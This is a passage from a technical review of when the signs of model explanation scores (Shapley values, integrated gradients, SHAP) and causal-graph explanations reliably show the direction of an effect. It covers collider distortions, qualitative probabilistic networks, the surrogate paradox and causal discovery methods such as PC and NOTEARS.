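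Others had proved narrower limits. Hidde Fokkema and colleagues showed that methods whose scores change smoothly can fail near a decision boundary, where the best direction for an applicant to move should switch. Tessa Han and colleagues showed that scores of this kind always fail to match the model in some region. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is stronger because the mismatch can occur at the case the scores are meant to explain.

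### How often the signs disagree

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate an average over a family of very simple models. One member of the family is

$$f(x) = ax^2 - x$$

with a drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the input is x = 1, and the baseline values have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.6. Completeness fixes the score, and calculus gives the slope:

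$$\text{score} = (a-1) - 0.6a = 0.4a - 1\qquad\qquad \text{slope} = 2a - 1$$

The score is negative and the slope positive whenever a lies between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time. At a = 1, for instance, the output is 0, which is below the baseline average of 0.6, but it increases with a.

Under the general result, the two signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time for any power of x from the second upwards, if the average of that power over the baseline lies between 0.5 and 1. The proof also requires the baseline to average 0, a condition missing from the statement of the result. Without it, the rate can fall below that range. If every baseline value were 0.9, the signs would disagree less than 1% of the time, because the score would then compare the input with a nearby point.

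Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained neural networks on eight datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were image collections. They trained ten networks on each dataset and explained 20 cases per network. To find the true direction of an effect, they moved one feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and checked which way gave the higher average output. They then tried to predict that direction from the score, counting any score above a threshold as "up".

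With Shapley values and integrated gradients, the predictions were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The same was true when the task was to decide whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. A hospital might ask this about a watermark on an X-ray, which should make no difference. Gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, as did two related methods, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of a case, and LIME, which fits a linear model around the case. On images, every method was close to guessing. The researchers suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often simple enough for the slope at one point to hold over the whole range tested.

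Some of the failure probably comes from how they read the scores. Counting a high score as "up" gives the wrong answer even for a linear model when a helpful feature is below its baseline. This fits their finding that integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum than when it was the average. No value lies below the minimum, so a positive score then means that the average slope along the path is positive. Dividing each score by the feature's deviation from its baseline might have helped in the other experiments too. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers every rule for reading a score, including rules that use the patient's values and the baseline.

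Their remedy is to run the model again with changed inputs, as the clerk did with the age on Hans's form. For one feature and one proposed change, this takes one extra run. Larger questions need more runs. For example, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, over 90% of the cases where changing any of ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. The calculation assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change, since otherwise the runs could miss a narrow spike between the tested values. The number of runs also grows exponentially with the number of features that change together.

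### A minus sign from a collider

Running the model again settles what the model does, but many readers want to know about the outcome. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a score can have a misleading sign for that purpose, even when the predictor is as good as possible. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to test for diabetes (Y = 1 if the patient has it, and 0 if not). The patient was supposed to skip breakfast but ate carbohydrates C:

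$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

In this invented population, 15% of patients have diabetes, regardless of how much they eat for breakfast. Glucose is a *collider*, a variable with two causes that become associated once its value is known. Among patients with high glucose, diabetes is less likely in those who had a large breakfast, because the breakfast accounts for the reading.

Take a patient with a glucose of 140 and a carbohydrate intake of 90. The equation and the spread of values in the example give these probabilities of diabetes:

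| What is known | Probability of diabetes |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 15% |
| Carbohydrates | 15% |
| Glucose | 61% |
| Both | 11% |

Carbohydrates contribute nothing if they are added first and −50 points if they are added after glucose, so their conditional Shapley value is −25 points. Glucose contributes +46 points if it is added first and −4 if it is added after carbohydrates, for an average of +21. A reader who sees the negative value for carbohydrates could easily conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

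Martin and Haufe's *causal-context Shapley values* avoid this by treating the feature under study differently from the features already known, which they call its context. They observe the feature but set the context by intervention:

$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = E[Y \mid X_j,\, do(S)] - E[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The score averages this quantity over all contexts S, with the usual Shapley weights. If somebody sets a patient's glucose to 140 from outside, the value no longer carries information about its causes, so knowing about breakfast changes nothing and carbohydrates score 0. Glucose keeps its +21, because breakfast has no causes in the graph and setting it is the same as observing it. The scores now total +21, although the probability fell by 4 points. Martin and Haufe accept this loss of completeness to remove the false association. They prove that a feature scores zero if it has no paths to the outcome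 or if colliders block all its paths.

#### What the minus sign is true of

The original minus sign is still correct as a description of the predictor. The best possible predictor in this example is approximately

$$P(Y=1\mid G,C) = \sigma\big(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\big)$$

where σ is an increasing function that turns any number into a probability. If a clerk enters a higher carbohydrate intake and leaves the glucose reading alone, the predicted probability falls. If the patient actually eats more before the test, glucose rises by just enough to cancel this, and the prediction stays the same. Neither change affects whether the patient has diabetes.

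| Change | Predicted probability | Diabetes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter more carbohydrates on the form | Falls | No change |
| Eat more before the test | No change | No change |

Martin and Haufe object that Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values also give carbohydrates a negative score. That is a good objection if someone uses the score to learn about diabetes, but the negative sign is useful to an engineer who wants to know how the predictor uses its inputs. A score of 0 would hide that the predictor relies on breakfast to interpret the glucose reading. Jung and colleagues' do-Shapley values give both features 0, because neither causes diabetes.

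A causal-context score is not a causal effect either. The method removes the distortion from colliders but keeps the other associations, including those that run from effect to cause. Glucose scores +21 although it is only a symptom of diabetes, like chest pain in the lung cancer example. A feature that only shares a common cause with the outcome could also get a score.

In a second invented example, conditional Shapley values often have the wrong sign for a real cause. Body-mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both raise two measures of blood sugar. Conditional Shapley values for body-mass index are mostly negative among people with a high index, because its association with diabetes turns negative over part of the range once blood sugar is known. The causal-context scores are positive, because setting either measure of blood sugar affects neither body-mass index nor diabetes, so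 every context gives the same result as no context.

Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 linear causal models at random. When a second feature acted mostly as a collider, observing it often changed the first feature's coefficient greatly, while intervening on it barely changed that coefficient. In real measurements of proteins in cells, PKC had a slight positive association with the target protein. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, but its causal-context values remained slightly positive. Nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, so the real data show only that the choice of method can change a sign. The evidence that the new sign is better comes from the invented examples.

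The method needs a causal graph and assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the recorded ones. It also requires two trained models for every feature and context, which becomes impractical with many features.

### Importance and direction inside a language model

A method can be good at finding which features matter but poor at finding the direction of their effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, measured these two abilities separately on GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They represented one layer's activity with 32,768 units similar to those in Anthropic's attribution graphs. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict from these units whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to score each unit's contribution to the prediction. They then strengthened units in the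 language model itself and measured how much its preference between "wonderful" and "awful" shifted.

For *importance*, they compared the size of each score with the size of the measured effect. For *direction*, they compared the two with their signs. These are the rank correlations for the 116 units in the main test, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none:

| Score | Importance | Direction |
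| --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP, linear classifier | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| SHAP, neural network | 0.28 | −0.16 |

SHAP's correlations with importance were modest but statistically significant, and those with direction were not. The linear classifier's plain weights showed the opposite pattern.

The formula for linear models explains much of this. Each SHAP score in the table is an average over 2,000 sentences. For the linear classifier, that average is the unit's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and in 100 baseline sentences. Both samples come at random from the same collection, so the difference is close to zero and its sign depends largely on chance. The sign of the score therefore also depends largely on chance, even though the sign of the weight shows the direction of the unit's effect.

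Scores for single sentences do not have this problem. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off units one at a time in 100 sentences and looked only at units that were active. The correlation with direction was 0.14 for the linear classifier's single-sentence scores and 0.09 for the neural network's, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. Single-sentence scores were no better than averaged scores on importance, and for the neural network they were clearly worse.

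Even the better figures for direction are low. This may be because SHAP explained the classifiers, while the experiments changed the language model. A score could accurately describe how a classifier uses a unit without predicting what the unit does in GPT-2. The positive results are also fragile. In ten repeats with random samples of 20 units, no correlation remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

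In a further test, they added a short phrase of praise or criticism to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from other sentences. SHAP was fairly good at picking out the units whose activity changed after an addition. It scored 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5, but only 0.52 after a deletion. So SHAP may miss cases where the absence of something from a text changes the model's answer.

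The study also gives a reason not to rely on agreement between methods. For the neural network, the sizes of the scores from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, well above their correlations with the measured effects.

### Correlated features and retrained models

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) examine what happens to explanations when a company retrains its model on the same data from a different random starting point. They study how features rank by the size of their scores, ignoring signs. In their example of a lender, income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated, and either may rank higher, depending on the training run.

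They prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all three of these properties:

- It agrees with the scores in each individual model.
- It stays the same when the model is retrained.
- It puts every pair of features in order.

The theorem assumes that retraining can produce one model in which income scores higher and another in which the debt ratio does. A ranking that stays the same must put one feature first for both models, so it contradicts the scores in one of them. For two features that are interchangeable in the data, the order reverses in up to half of all comparisons between retrained models. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

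The theorem does not cover signs, but correlation between features can reverse those too. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, nearly always have the same value. The models 2x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + 2x₂ then make nearly the same predictions. For a person who is one unit above average on both features, x₁ scores +2 in the first model and −1 in the second. Each score is correct for its own model, but either could mislead someone who took it as evidence about the effect of x₁ in the world, because the two models fit the data almost equally well.

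Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1%. Features that the data cannot separate then tie, so each feature in the example with two models would get +0.5. The average describes what models of this type tend to learn from the data, but a rejected applicant may need to know what the one model in use did.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity cannot guarantee correct conclusions about a model's local behaviour. The paper also incorrectly summarises this theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, although marginal Shapley values have both.

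### When the sign is reliable

Linear models are the easiest case, because the sign of the score and the sign of the feature's deviation from the baseline together give the direction. The same rule works for a *monotone* model, whose output either never falls or never rises as the feature increases, if the baseline is a single person. Every step in a Shapley value then replaces the baseline person's value with the patient's. If the patient's value is higher and the output never falls as the feature increases, no step can be negative. The rule also holds for integrated gradients, because the slope never changes sign along the path.

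The rule can fail even for a monotone model when the baseline is a whole population. Suppose a model squares its only input, and half the population has an input of 0 and half has 10. Someone with an input of 6 is above the average of 5, but their score is −14 because their output is 36 and the average output is 50. The score is negative even though a higher input always raises the output. A safer method is to compare the marginal Shapley values of two people who differ only in one feature. If the model's output always rises with that feature, the person with the higher feature value never has the lower score.

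When a model is not monotone, the gradient is a better guide to the effect of a small change than a score measured from a distant baseline, because it gives the direction at the present value. That direction may be wrong for a larger change, so an applicant considering a pay rise of a third would do better to have the lender run the model with the new salary.

The sign of a score is reliable for any model if the contrast is stated and its two sides differ in only one feature. The other features then contribute nothing, so by completeness the remaining feature's score equals the whole difference in output. In the earlier exercise example, the total effect on predicted mobility, compared with no exercise, was +12 points for 8 hours a week and +8 for 16 hours. Exercising for 16 hours rather than 8 therefore lowers the prediction by 4 points, even though 16 hours raises it compared with no exercise.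 Both signs are right, because the direction of the effect depends on which amounts of exercise are compared.

A feature that is the same on both sides of the comparison gets a score of 0, as with age in the question about men of Hans's age, but it may still affect the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of 0 for both inputs, integrated gradients give each a score of ½. If the baseline is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, the scores are 0 and 1, because only the second input differs from its baseline. Lowering the first input would still lower the output, despite its score of 0.

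## Combining signs along a chain and across several paths

Even if every arrow in a causal graph has the right sign, the sign of an effect that passes along several arrows still has to be worked out. For example, if age lowers health and health raises mobility, does age lower mobility? In the late 1980s, decades before the current explanation methods, computer scientists developed rules for answering such questions using graphs called *qualitative probabilistic networks*.

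Michael Wellman introduced these graphs in his 1988 doctoral thesis. They need only a sign for each arrow, whereas an ordinary probabilistic network needs a probability for each variable under every combination of its causes. Renooij and van der Gaag (2006), in *Enhanced Qualitative Probabilistic Networks for Resolving Trade-offs*, note that experts are often uncomfortable providing so many numbers.

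### What a sign means and how signs combine

Suppose A and B are yes-or-no variables, with an arrow from A to B. A has a positive influence on B if

$$P(b \mid a, x) \ge P(b \mid \bar a, x)\quad\text{for every } x$$

where a means that A is true, ā that it is false, and x is any combination of values of B's other direct causes. For a variable with many values, such as age, higher values of A must make higher values of B more likely, or at least no less likely. A negative influence reverses the inequality, and a zero influence requires equality. An arrow gets a "?" if its direction is unknown or changes with x. A drug that helps men and harms women therefore gets a "?", even if it helps on average.

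Two tables give the sign of a combined influence. The first is for arrows in sequence, and works like multiplication:

| In sequence (⊗) | + | − | 0 | ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **+** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **−** | − | + | 0 | ? |
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **?** | ? | ? | 0 | ? |

The second is for separate paths between the same two variables:

| In parallel (⊕) | + | − | 0 | ? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
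| **+** | + | ? | + | ? |
| **−** | ? | − | − | ? |
| **0** | + | − | 0 | ? |
| **?** | ? | ? | ? | ? |

If all the arrows have known signs, a "?" can arise only in the second table, when a positive path meets a negative one.

### Passing signs through Hans's graph

*Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013; first appeared around 1990) describes how to pass signs through a graph from one variable to the next. The first version of the method allowed only one path between any two variables, which excludes Hans's graph, where age affects health both directly and through nutrition. *Efficient Reasoning in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 1993) removed this restriction.

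Every variable starts with the sign 0. The user enters a plus or a minus for the variable they have learned about. This variable sends each neighbour a message, which is found by using the first table to combine the variable's sign with the sign of the arrow between them. The neighbour uses the second table to combine the message with the sign it already has. If its sign changes, it sends messages in turn.

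In Hans's graph, the arrow from age to health is negative and the other three are positive. Entering a plus for age gives:

| Message | Nutrition | Health | Mobility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Age → nutrition: + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Nutrition → health: + | + | + | 0 |
| Health → mobility: + | + | + | + |
| Age → health: − | + | ? | + |
| Health → mobility: ? | + | ? | ? |

No message passes from health back to nutrition, because two causes carry no information about each other through a shared effect until someone observes that effect. The procedure always stops, since a sign can change at most twice, first from 0 to plus or minus and then to "?". Here it shows that greater age improves nutrition, but it cannot determine the direction of the effects on health and mobility. Any variable that depended on mobility would also get a "?".

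### From signs to sentences

Henrion and Druzdzel turned such steps into text, an approach partly inspired by listening to people reason aloud. In their example, Harry starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house, either because of a cold or because he is allergic to a cat. He sees paw marks on the furniture and then hears a dog bark. The explanation of how the barking affects the probability of a cold has four steps:

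| Step | Direction of reasoning | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barking is evidence of a dog | From effect to cause | + |
| A dog helps to explain the paw marks, which weakens the evidence for a cat | Between two causes of a known effect | − |
| A cat is less likely, so an allergy is less likely | From cause to effect | + |
| An allergy explains less of the sneezing, so a cold is more likely | Between two causes of a known effect | − |

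The direction of reasoning determines the form of each sentence, and the sign determines whether the probability goes up or down. The two minus signs cancel, so the barking makes a cold more likely. In the example, the probability of a cold is 52% after the sneezing, falls to about 27% after the paw marks and rises to 44% after the barking.

The minuses come from colliders, like the one between breakfast and diabetes in the glucose example. Henrion and Druzdzel prove that learning about one cause, A, makes another cause, B, less likely (or leaves it unchanged) once the effect c is known if

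$$P(c\mid a,b)\,P(c\mid \bar a,\bar b)\;\le\;P(c\mid a,\bar b)\,P(c\mid \bar a,b)$$

This assumes that A and B are otherwise independent. The condition holds when either cause alone can produce the effect, but the sign can reverse when the effect requires both. For example, after seeing smoke, finding flammable material can make a source of ignition more likely.

Such an explanation is about what to believe, not what causes what, since a barking dog does not cause a cold. A causal explanation can use only the steps that run from cause to effect. In Hans's graph, entering a sign for age produces only such steps, because nothing in the graph causes age. An explanation in the style of Harry's would be: "High age improves nutrition, and better nutrition improves health. High age also harms health directly, so its overall effect on health and mobility is unknown."

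Druzdzel describes other automatic explanations in *Qualitative Verbal Explanations in Bayesian Belief Networks*, including sentences about a network's structure. Henrion and Druzdzel also suggest comparing whole scenarios, which works when there are several paths. When sneezing is the only evidence, a cold without a cat is about as likely as a cat allergy without a cold. Their program explains this using "because" and "although", as structural causal explanations do, but it weighs the two sides by their probabilities.

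### When the total effect reverses the sign

Numbers can settle what the signs leave open. Dhami and Kersting's simulated patient data carry over part of each value from the year before. Without this carry-over and the noise, the equations are

$$N = 0.5A,\qquad H = -0.2A + 0.6N,\qquad M = 0.5H$$

for age A, nutrition N, health H and mobility M. One extra year of age then has these effects:

| Path from age | Effect on health | Effect on mobility |
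| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to health | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Through nutrition | 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.3 | +0.15 |
| Total | +0.1 | +0.05 |

In this model, older patients are healthier on average. "His health is bad because his age is high" is true of the direct effect of age but false of its total effect.

For example, a patient 20 years older than average might have nutrition 10 points above average, as expected at his age, but health 5 points below average. His age lowered his health by 4 points directly, and his nutrition raised it by 6, so influences missing from the graph must have lowered it by 7. If he had been of average age, his nutrition would have been average too, and his health would have been 7 points below average instead of 5. His high age therefore improved his health overall, but under the rules it counts as a reason for his bad health.

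The original version of the method leaves out the arrow from age to nutrition, so its explanation doesn't show the reversal. It presents good nutrition as a separate factor that happened to counteract the effect of his old age, but in this model his nutrition is good because he is old.

The same signs can also fit data where the sentence is right. In the original data, Hans's age directly lowers his health by about 55 points and raises it by only about 11 through nutrition, so old age is a reason for his bad health. The two data sets have identical signs on all four arrows, so no rule that uses only those signs can give the right total effect for both.

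Even within the 2025 data, the sign of age's effect on health can depend on how long one waits. Nutrition takes several years to respond fully to a change in age, because 60% of it carries over each year. If health responds to the current level of nutrition, a patient who becomes permanently one year older has health about 0.03 points lower in the first year and 0.02 lower in the second. The effect is close to zero in the third year and positive from then on, approaching +0.1.

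Dhami and Kersting sketch a way to combine arrows in sequence. When a user hides a variable between two others, the program joins them with a new arrow whose strength is the product of the strengths along the path. Hiding nutrition would create an arrow of +0.3 from age to health, next to the existing one of −0.2. The sketch doesn't include a step for adding the strengths of parallel arrows. Applying the rules to each arrow separately would produce the explanation that health is bad both *because* age is high and *although* age is high. Adding the strengths first would give +0.1, so the explanation would use only "although".

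### Resolving an unknown sign

Context can sometimes remove a "?". If a doctor already knows a patient's nutrition, she learns nothing more about it from his age. This blocks the path through nutrition and leaves only the negative path, so among patients with the same nutrition, the older ones are less healthy. "Because his age is high" is therefore a good answer to the question of why his health is bad for someone who eats so well.

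When paths have conflicting signs, finding the sign of the total effect requires some information about strength. Renooij and van der Gaag add two signs for strong influences, and let a strong influence outweigh a conflicting weak one. In their fictitious example, antibiotics reduce the probability of typhoid fever from 35% to 1%, and typhoid raises the probability of diarrhoea by about 80 percentage points. But antibiotics also raise the probability of a change in the gut bacteria from 45% to 50%, which raises the probability of diarrhoea by about 15 points. The effect of antibiotics on diarrhoea is unknown with ordinary signs, but negative if the typhoid path has strong signs and the other path has weak ones. The full probabilities confirm this, since antibiotics reduce the probability of diarrhoea from 35% to 9%.

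Labelling each sign as strong or weak would not settle the effect of age on health in the 2025 data. If "strong" means a coefficient of at least 0.4 in size, both arrows on the path through nutrition are strong and the direct arrow is weak. But the combined effect of two strong arrows in sequence might be only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while a weak arrow could be almost 0.4. Renooij and van der Gaag's algorithm has to track this weakening along each path.

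Other researchers have used more precise information. Simon Parsons added signs for influences that make an effect certain or impossible, and these influences override any that conflict with them. Chao-Lin Liu and Wellman used numerical probabilities wherever the signs conflict, which resolves every case but requires the numbers that the signs were meant to replace.

A program can also report what information would resolve an unknown sign. Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues describe an algorithm for this in *Pivotal Pruning of Trade-offs in QPNs* and *Zooming in on Trade-offs in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*. It looks for the *pivot*, the earliest variable with a "?" whose sign would settle the sign of the variable of interest. For the effect of age on mobility, the pivot is health. The algorithm then reports that age lowers health, and therefore mobility, if its direct effect on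 health is stronger than its effect through nutrition, and raises them otherwise. This is more useful than "unknown" because the doctor learns which two effects to compare.

A clinical trial, for instance, may also reveal the sign of a total effect without revealing the strength of each arrow. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* treats such knowledge as separate information about a pair of variables. An explanation program could store the signs of total effects as well as those of the arrows, and use the total-effect signs when paths have opposite signs.

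### When signs multiply along a single chain

Signs that describe average effects can mislead even when there is only one path. Suppose a painkiller affects mobility only by changing how much people exercise. Half the patients have a damaged joint. The drug relieves their pain, so they exercise more, which harms the joint further. It makes the other patients drowsy, so they exercise less, although exercise would improve their mobility.

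| | Damaged joint | Healthy joint | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effect of the drug on weekly hours of exercise | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Effect of one more hour on mobility | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| Effect of the drug on mobility | −3 | −3 | −3 |

The drug worsens every patient's mobility, even though on average it increases exercise and exercise improves mobility. Multiplying these two positive signs therefore gives the wrong sign for the drug's effect on mobility.

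Medical researchers call this the *surrogate paradox*. A surrogate is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) lists four forms of the paradox, one for each combination of plus and minus signs along the chain. In each form, the treatment's actual effect on the outcome has the opposite sign to the product of those signs.

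Wellman's definition prevents the mistake if the graph includes the condition of the joint. The drug's effect on exercise then depends on the joint's condition, which is another direct cause of exercise, so the arrow from the drug to exercise gets a "?". The arrow from exercise to mobility gets one too. An analyst without data on joints who estimated only the averages would put a plus on both arrows.

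A curved effect can cause the same problem even when patients do not differ. In the earlier exercise example, a little more exercise than 4 hours a week would improve everybody's health, but a programme that moved them all to 16 hours would harm it.

VanderWeele and Robins (2009), in *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs*, give causal conditions for putting signs on arrows. A cause has a positive *monotonic effect* on an outcome if raising the cause never lowers the outcome for any individual, whatever the values of the outcome's other causes. It has a positive *weak monotonic effect* if raising it never makes high values of the outcome less likely, whatever the values of those other causes. The epidemiology guide *Causal Diagrams* gives the resulting rule that a path's sign is the product of its arrows' signs, and is undefined if any arrow has no sign.

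The reason is easiest to see for a single chain, in which T affects S, and S affects Y. If T affects Y only through S, and no hidden variable affects more than one of them, then

$$P(Y>y\mid do(T=t)) = \sum_s P(Y>y\mid S=s)\,P(S=s\mid do(T=t))$$

If raising T moves probability towards higher values of S, and higher values of S never make high values of Y less likely, this sum cannot fall. The same argument extends to longer chains and to negative signs. It fails in the painkiller example because the condition of the joint affects both exercise and mobility. It fails for the exercise programme because health falls again when people exercise too much.

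When the treatment also affects the outcome directly, the signs along the chain are not enough to determine the sign of the total effect. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions under which a positive effect on a surrogate implies a positive effect on the outcome. The treatment must shift the surrogate upwards, higher values of the surrogate must go with higher outcomes, and treated people must do better than untreated people with the same surrogate value. In the 2025 data, with age as the treatment, nutrition as the surrogate and health as the outcome, the first two conditions hold, but the third fails because older patients are less healthy than younger patients with the same nutrition.

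Correct average signs are not enough to explain one person's case. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives an example in which a treatment never lowers anyone's surrogate, a higher surrogate never harms anyone, and the treatment's average effect on the outcome is not negative, yet some individuals are worse off with the treatment. The treatment must harm them through a path that bypasses the surrogate, because the first two conditions rule out harm through the surrogate.

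### What an accurate sentence would state

For the patient who is 20 years older than average, an accurate explanation would give both effects of his age and their total:

> "Compared with average age, his high age lowered his health by 4 points directly but raised it by 6 through better nutrition, a net increase of 2. Influences missing from the graph lowered his health by 7 points, leaving it 5 below average."

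A shorter version could leave out the numbers but keep the words "directly" and "overall", as in "High age harmed his health directly, but overall it helped, because it improved his nutrition." Changing the rules to use only total effects would not be enough, because the explanation would then be that his health is bad "although his age is high". That would leave out the direct harm, which a doctor may want to treat.

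If only the signs are known and the paths have opposite signs, the explanation should leave the overall direction undecided, as in "High age harms health directly but helps it through nutrition, and the overall effect depends on which is stronger." A program can check for this case before writing the explanation by passing a plus sign from each cause through the graph. If the result is "?", a plain "because" can refer only to the direct effect.

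## Where the causal graph comes from and what errors in it do

Explaining only a model's own computation requires no causal graph of the world. Nearly all other methods start from one, and in most of the examples so far the graph was correct because the examples used invented data. In real cases the graph is often the hardest part to get. Karimi argues that researchers disagree about how to explain models because the correct explanation depends on a causal model that exists but is hard to find. An analyst can ask experts for the causal model, look for it in data, or run experiments on the trained model.

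### Experts and experiments

Experts can rule out some arrows, such as one from health to age. Published findings can also supply this knowledge, as with the gene network that Michiels and colleagues took from a database. But experts also simplify, as Wang and colleagues admit they did for their health data. Heskes and colleagues ask only for a rough order of causes, so an expert needs to know less. The rules for structural causal explanations work the same way whatever the graph's source. Dhami and Kersting accept a graph from an expert, from data, from a full structural causal model or from the data scientist's own reasoning.

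Experiments on the model can show what affects its output. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) describes how Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". After users edited the picture to lighten the skin, the label changed to "monocular". Little else in the picture had changed, which suggests that skin colour influenced the label. Google revised the service but denied that there was evidence of systemic bias. Such experiments can't show how features affect one another in the world. For example, changing the age on a patient's form doesn't show whether age affects health.

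Records of real patients do contain some information about this, and programs for *causal discovery* try to extract it.

### Why data often leave an arrow's direction open

Suppose X and Y both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and their correlation is 0.6. Two linear models fit these data:

$$X\to Y:\;\; Y = 0.6X + U_Y\qquad\qquad Y\to X:\;\; X = 0.6Y + U_X$$

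If the noise is also normal, with a variance of 0.64, both models produce the same data, so no number of records can distinguish them. But raising X by 1 raises Y by 0.6 if X affects Y, and doesn't change Y if Y affects X. A hidden variable that affects both X and Y could also produce the same data.

A third variable sometimes helps determine the direction of an effect. The *PC algorithm*, a widely used discovery method, starts with a line between every two variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, or become independent once the values of some others are known. It then looks for colliders, which are variables with two causes in the graph. If X and Z are independent but become associated once Y is known, both must cause Y. Most other patterns are ambiguous. If X and Z are associated but become independent once Y is known, the graph could be X → Y → Z, Z → Y → X or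 X ← Y → Z. Graphs that imply the same independences are *Markov equivalent*, and PC leaves a line without an arrowhead if its direction differs between them.

Independence tests could not determine the direction of any arrow in Hans's graph. Age and nutrition both affect health, but they are also linked to each other, so they do not show the pattern of a collider. Eight graphs, including the true one, imply the same independences, and in some of them mobility affects health and health affects age. Telling the program that nothing on the list affects age eliminates six of the eight. The remaining two differ only in whether nutrition affects health or health affects nutrition.

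PC also assumes that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow. If age's direct effect on health exactly cancelled its effect through nutrition, PC would wrongly remove the arrow from age to health.

Other methods determine more arrows by making stronger assumptions. *LiNGAM* can determine all of them if every effect is linear, no hidden variable affects two recorded ones, and the noise does not follow a normal distribution. The direction of some non-linear effects can also be determined. But a program returns arrows whether or not its assumptions hold. Zečević and colleagues ran a program called DAG-GNN on real measurements of altitude and temperature. The arrow pointed either from altitude to temperature or from temperature to altitude, depending on the program's random starting numbers.

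### A sentence from any learned graph

Zečević and colleagues prove that the output of any graph learner can yield a structural causal explanation, though that explanation may not be true. They conclude that all graph learners, including future ones, are explainable.

The theorem is slightly too broad, because the PC algorithm can return lines without arrowheads, and the rules apply only when it is clear which variable is the cause. If the table recorded such a line as an arrow in each direction, the program would explain health by nutrition and nutrition by health. The proof that the procedure always stops assumes a graph without loops. Dhami and Kersting suggest filtering out loops when the program writes the sentence.

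To see what the sentences would reveal about a graph learner, Zečević and colleagues tried NOTEARS on four datasets. NOTEARS looks for a table of coefficients W that solves

$$\min_W\; \lVert X - XW\rVert^2 + \lVert W\rVert_1\qquad\text{subject to } h(W)=0$$

where X is here the whole data table. The first term is the error in predicting each variable from the others, the second favours graphs with few and weak arrows, and h(W) is 0 only if the graph has no loops.

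The explanations for the altitude data and a simulated dataset on fuel use were as expected. For Hans, the learned graph had an extra arrow from age to mobility, and the arrow from nutrition to health had a minus sign instead of a plus. The resulting explanation was that Hans's mobility is bad despite his high age, mostly because of his health, which is bad mostly because of his good food habits.

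The assumption of linear effects, which the researchers blame for the wrong sign, does not hold in these data, but it can't be the whole reason. In the published equations for the data, only the effect of age on health is curved, so a linear regression of health on both age and nutrition would still give nutrition its correct coefficient of +0.5. If the regression left out age, nutrition's coefficient would probably be negative, because the well-nourished patients are mostly old. An error in one arrow of the graph can therefore reverse the sign estimated for another.

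NOTEARS made a smaller error on the kidney stone data, where it reversed the arrow between a patient's condition and the choice of treatment. The explanation for one patient correctly gave his poor condition as the reason he did not recover. But it also described his condition as poor despite the treatment, as if treatment affected the size of the stone.

Zečević and colleagues consider such sentences useful because the one about food habits made the error in the graph obvious. But readers can spot an error this way only if they already know roughly what the answer should be. They could easily miss a wrong arrow that led to a plausible sentence.

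#### Using explanations to correct the graph

If wrong explanations can expose a bad graph, correct ones might help a program learn a better graph. Zečević and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to NOTEARS for graphs that contradict known explanations. NOTEARS relies on gradients, which the yes-or-no rules don't have, so they first trained a neural network to imitate the rules. They generated 70 random linear causal models and used graph learning to obtain 70 more graphs. Asking 50 why-questions about each of the 140 graphs gave them 7,000 explanations.

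They then ran NOTEARS with only 10 data samples per graph, with and without the penalty. In the runs with the penalty, NOTEARS also had access to between 1 and 50 explanations. The penalty reduced the number of false arrows, and in the example that improved most, NOTEARS also recovered some true arrows that it missed without the penalty.

The researchers call this initial evidence and say that more experiments are needed to establish an improvement. All the causal models were linear, as NOTEARS assumes. The explanations also contained correct information about the arrows and their signs, so it is not surprising that they helped with only 10 samples. An expert could supply the same information by naming the arrows directly, and comparing explanations with that simpler approach would show whether they add anything. Zečević and colleagues studied explanations as a penalty again in their 2026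 paper on Causal Articulation Theory.

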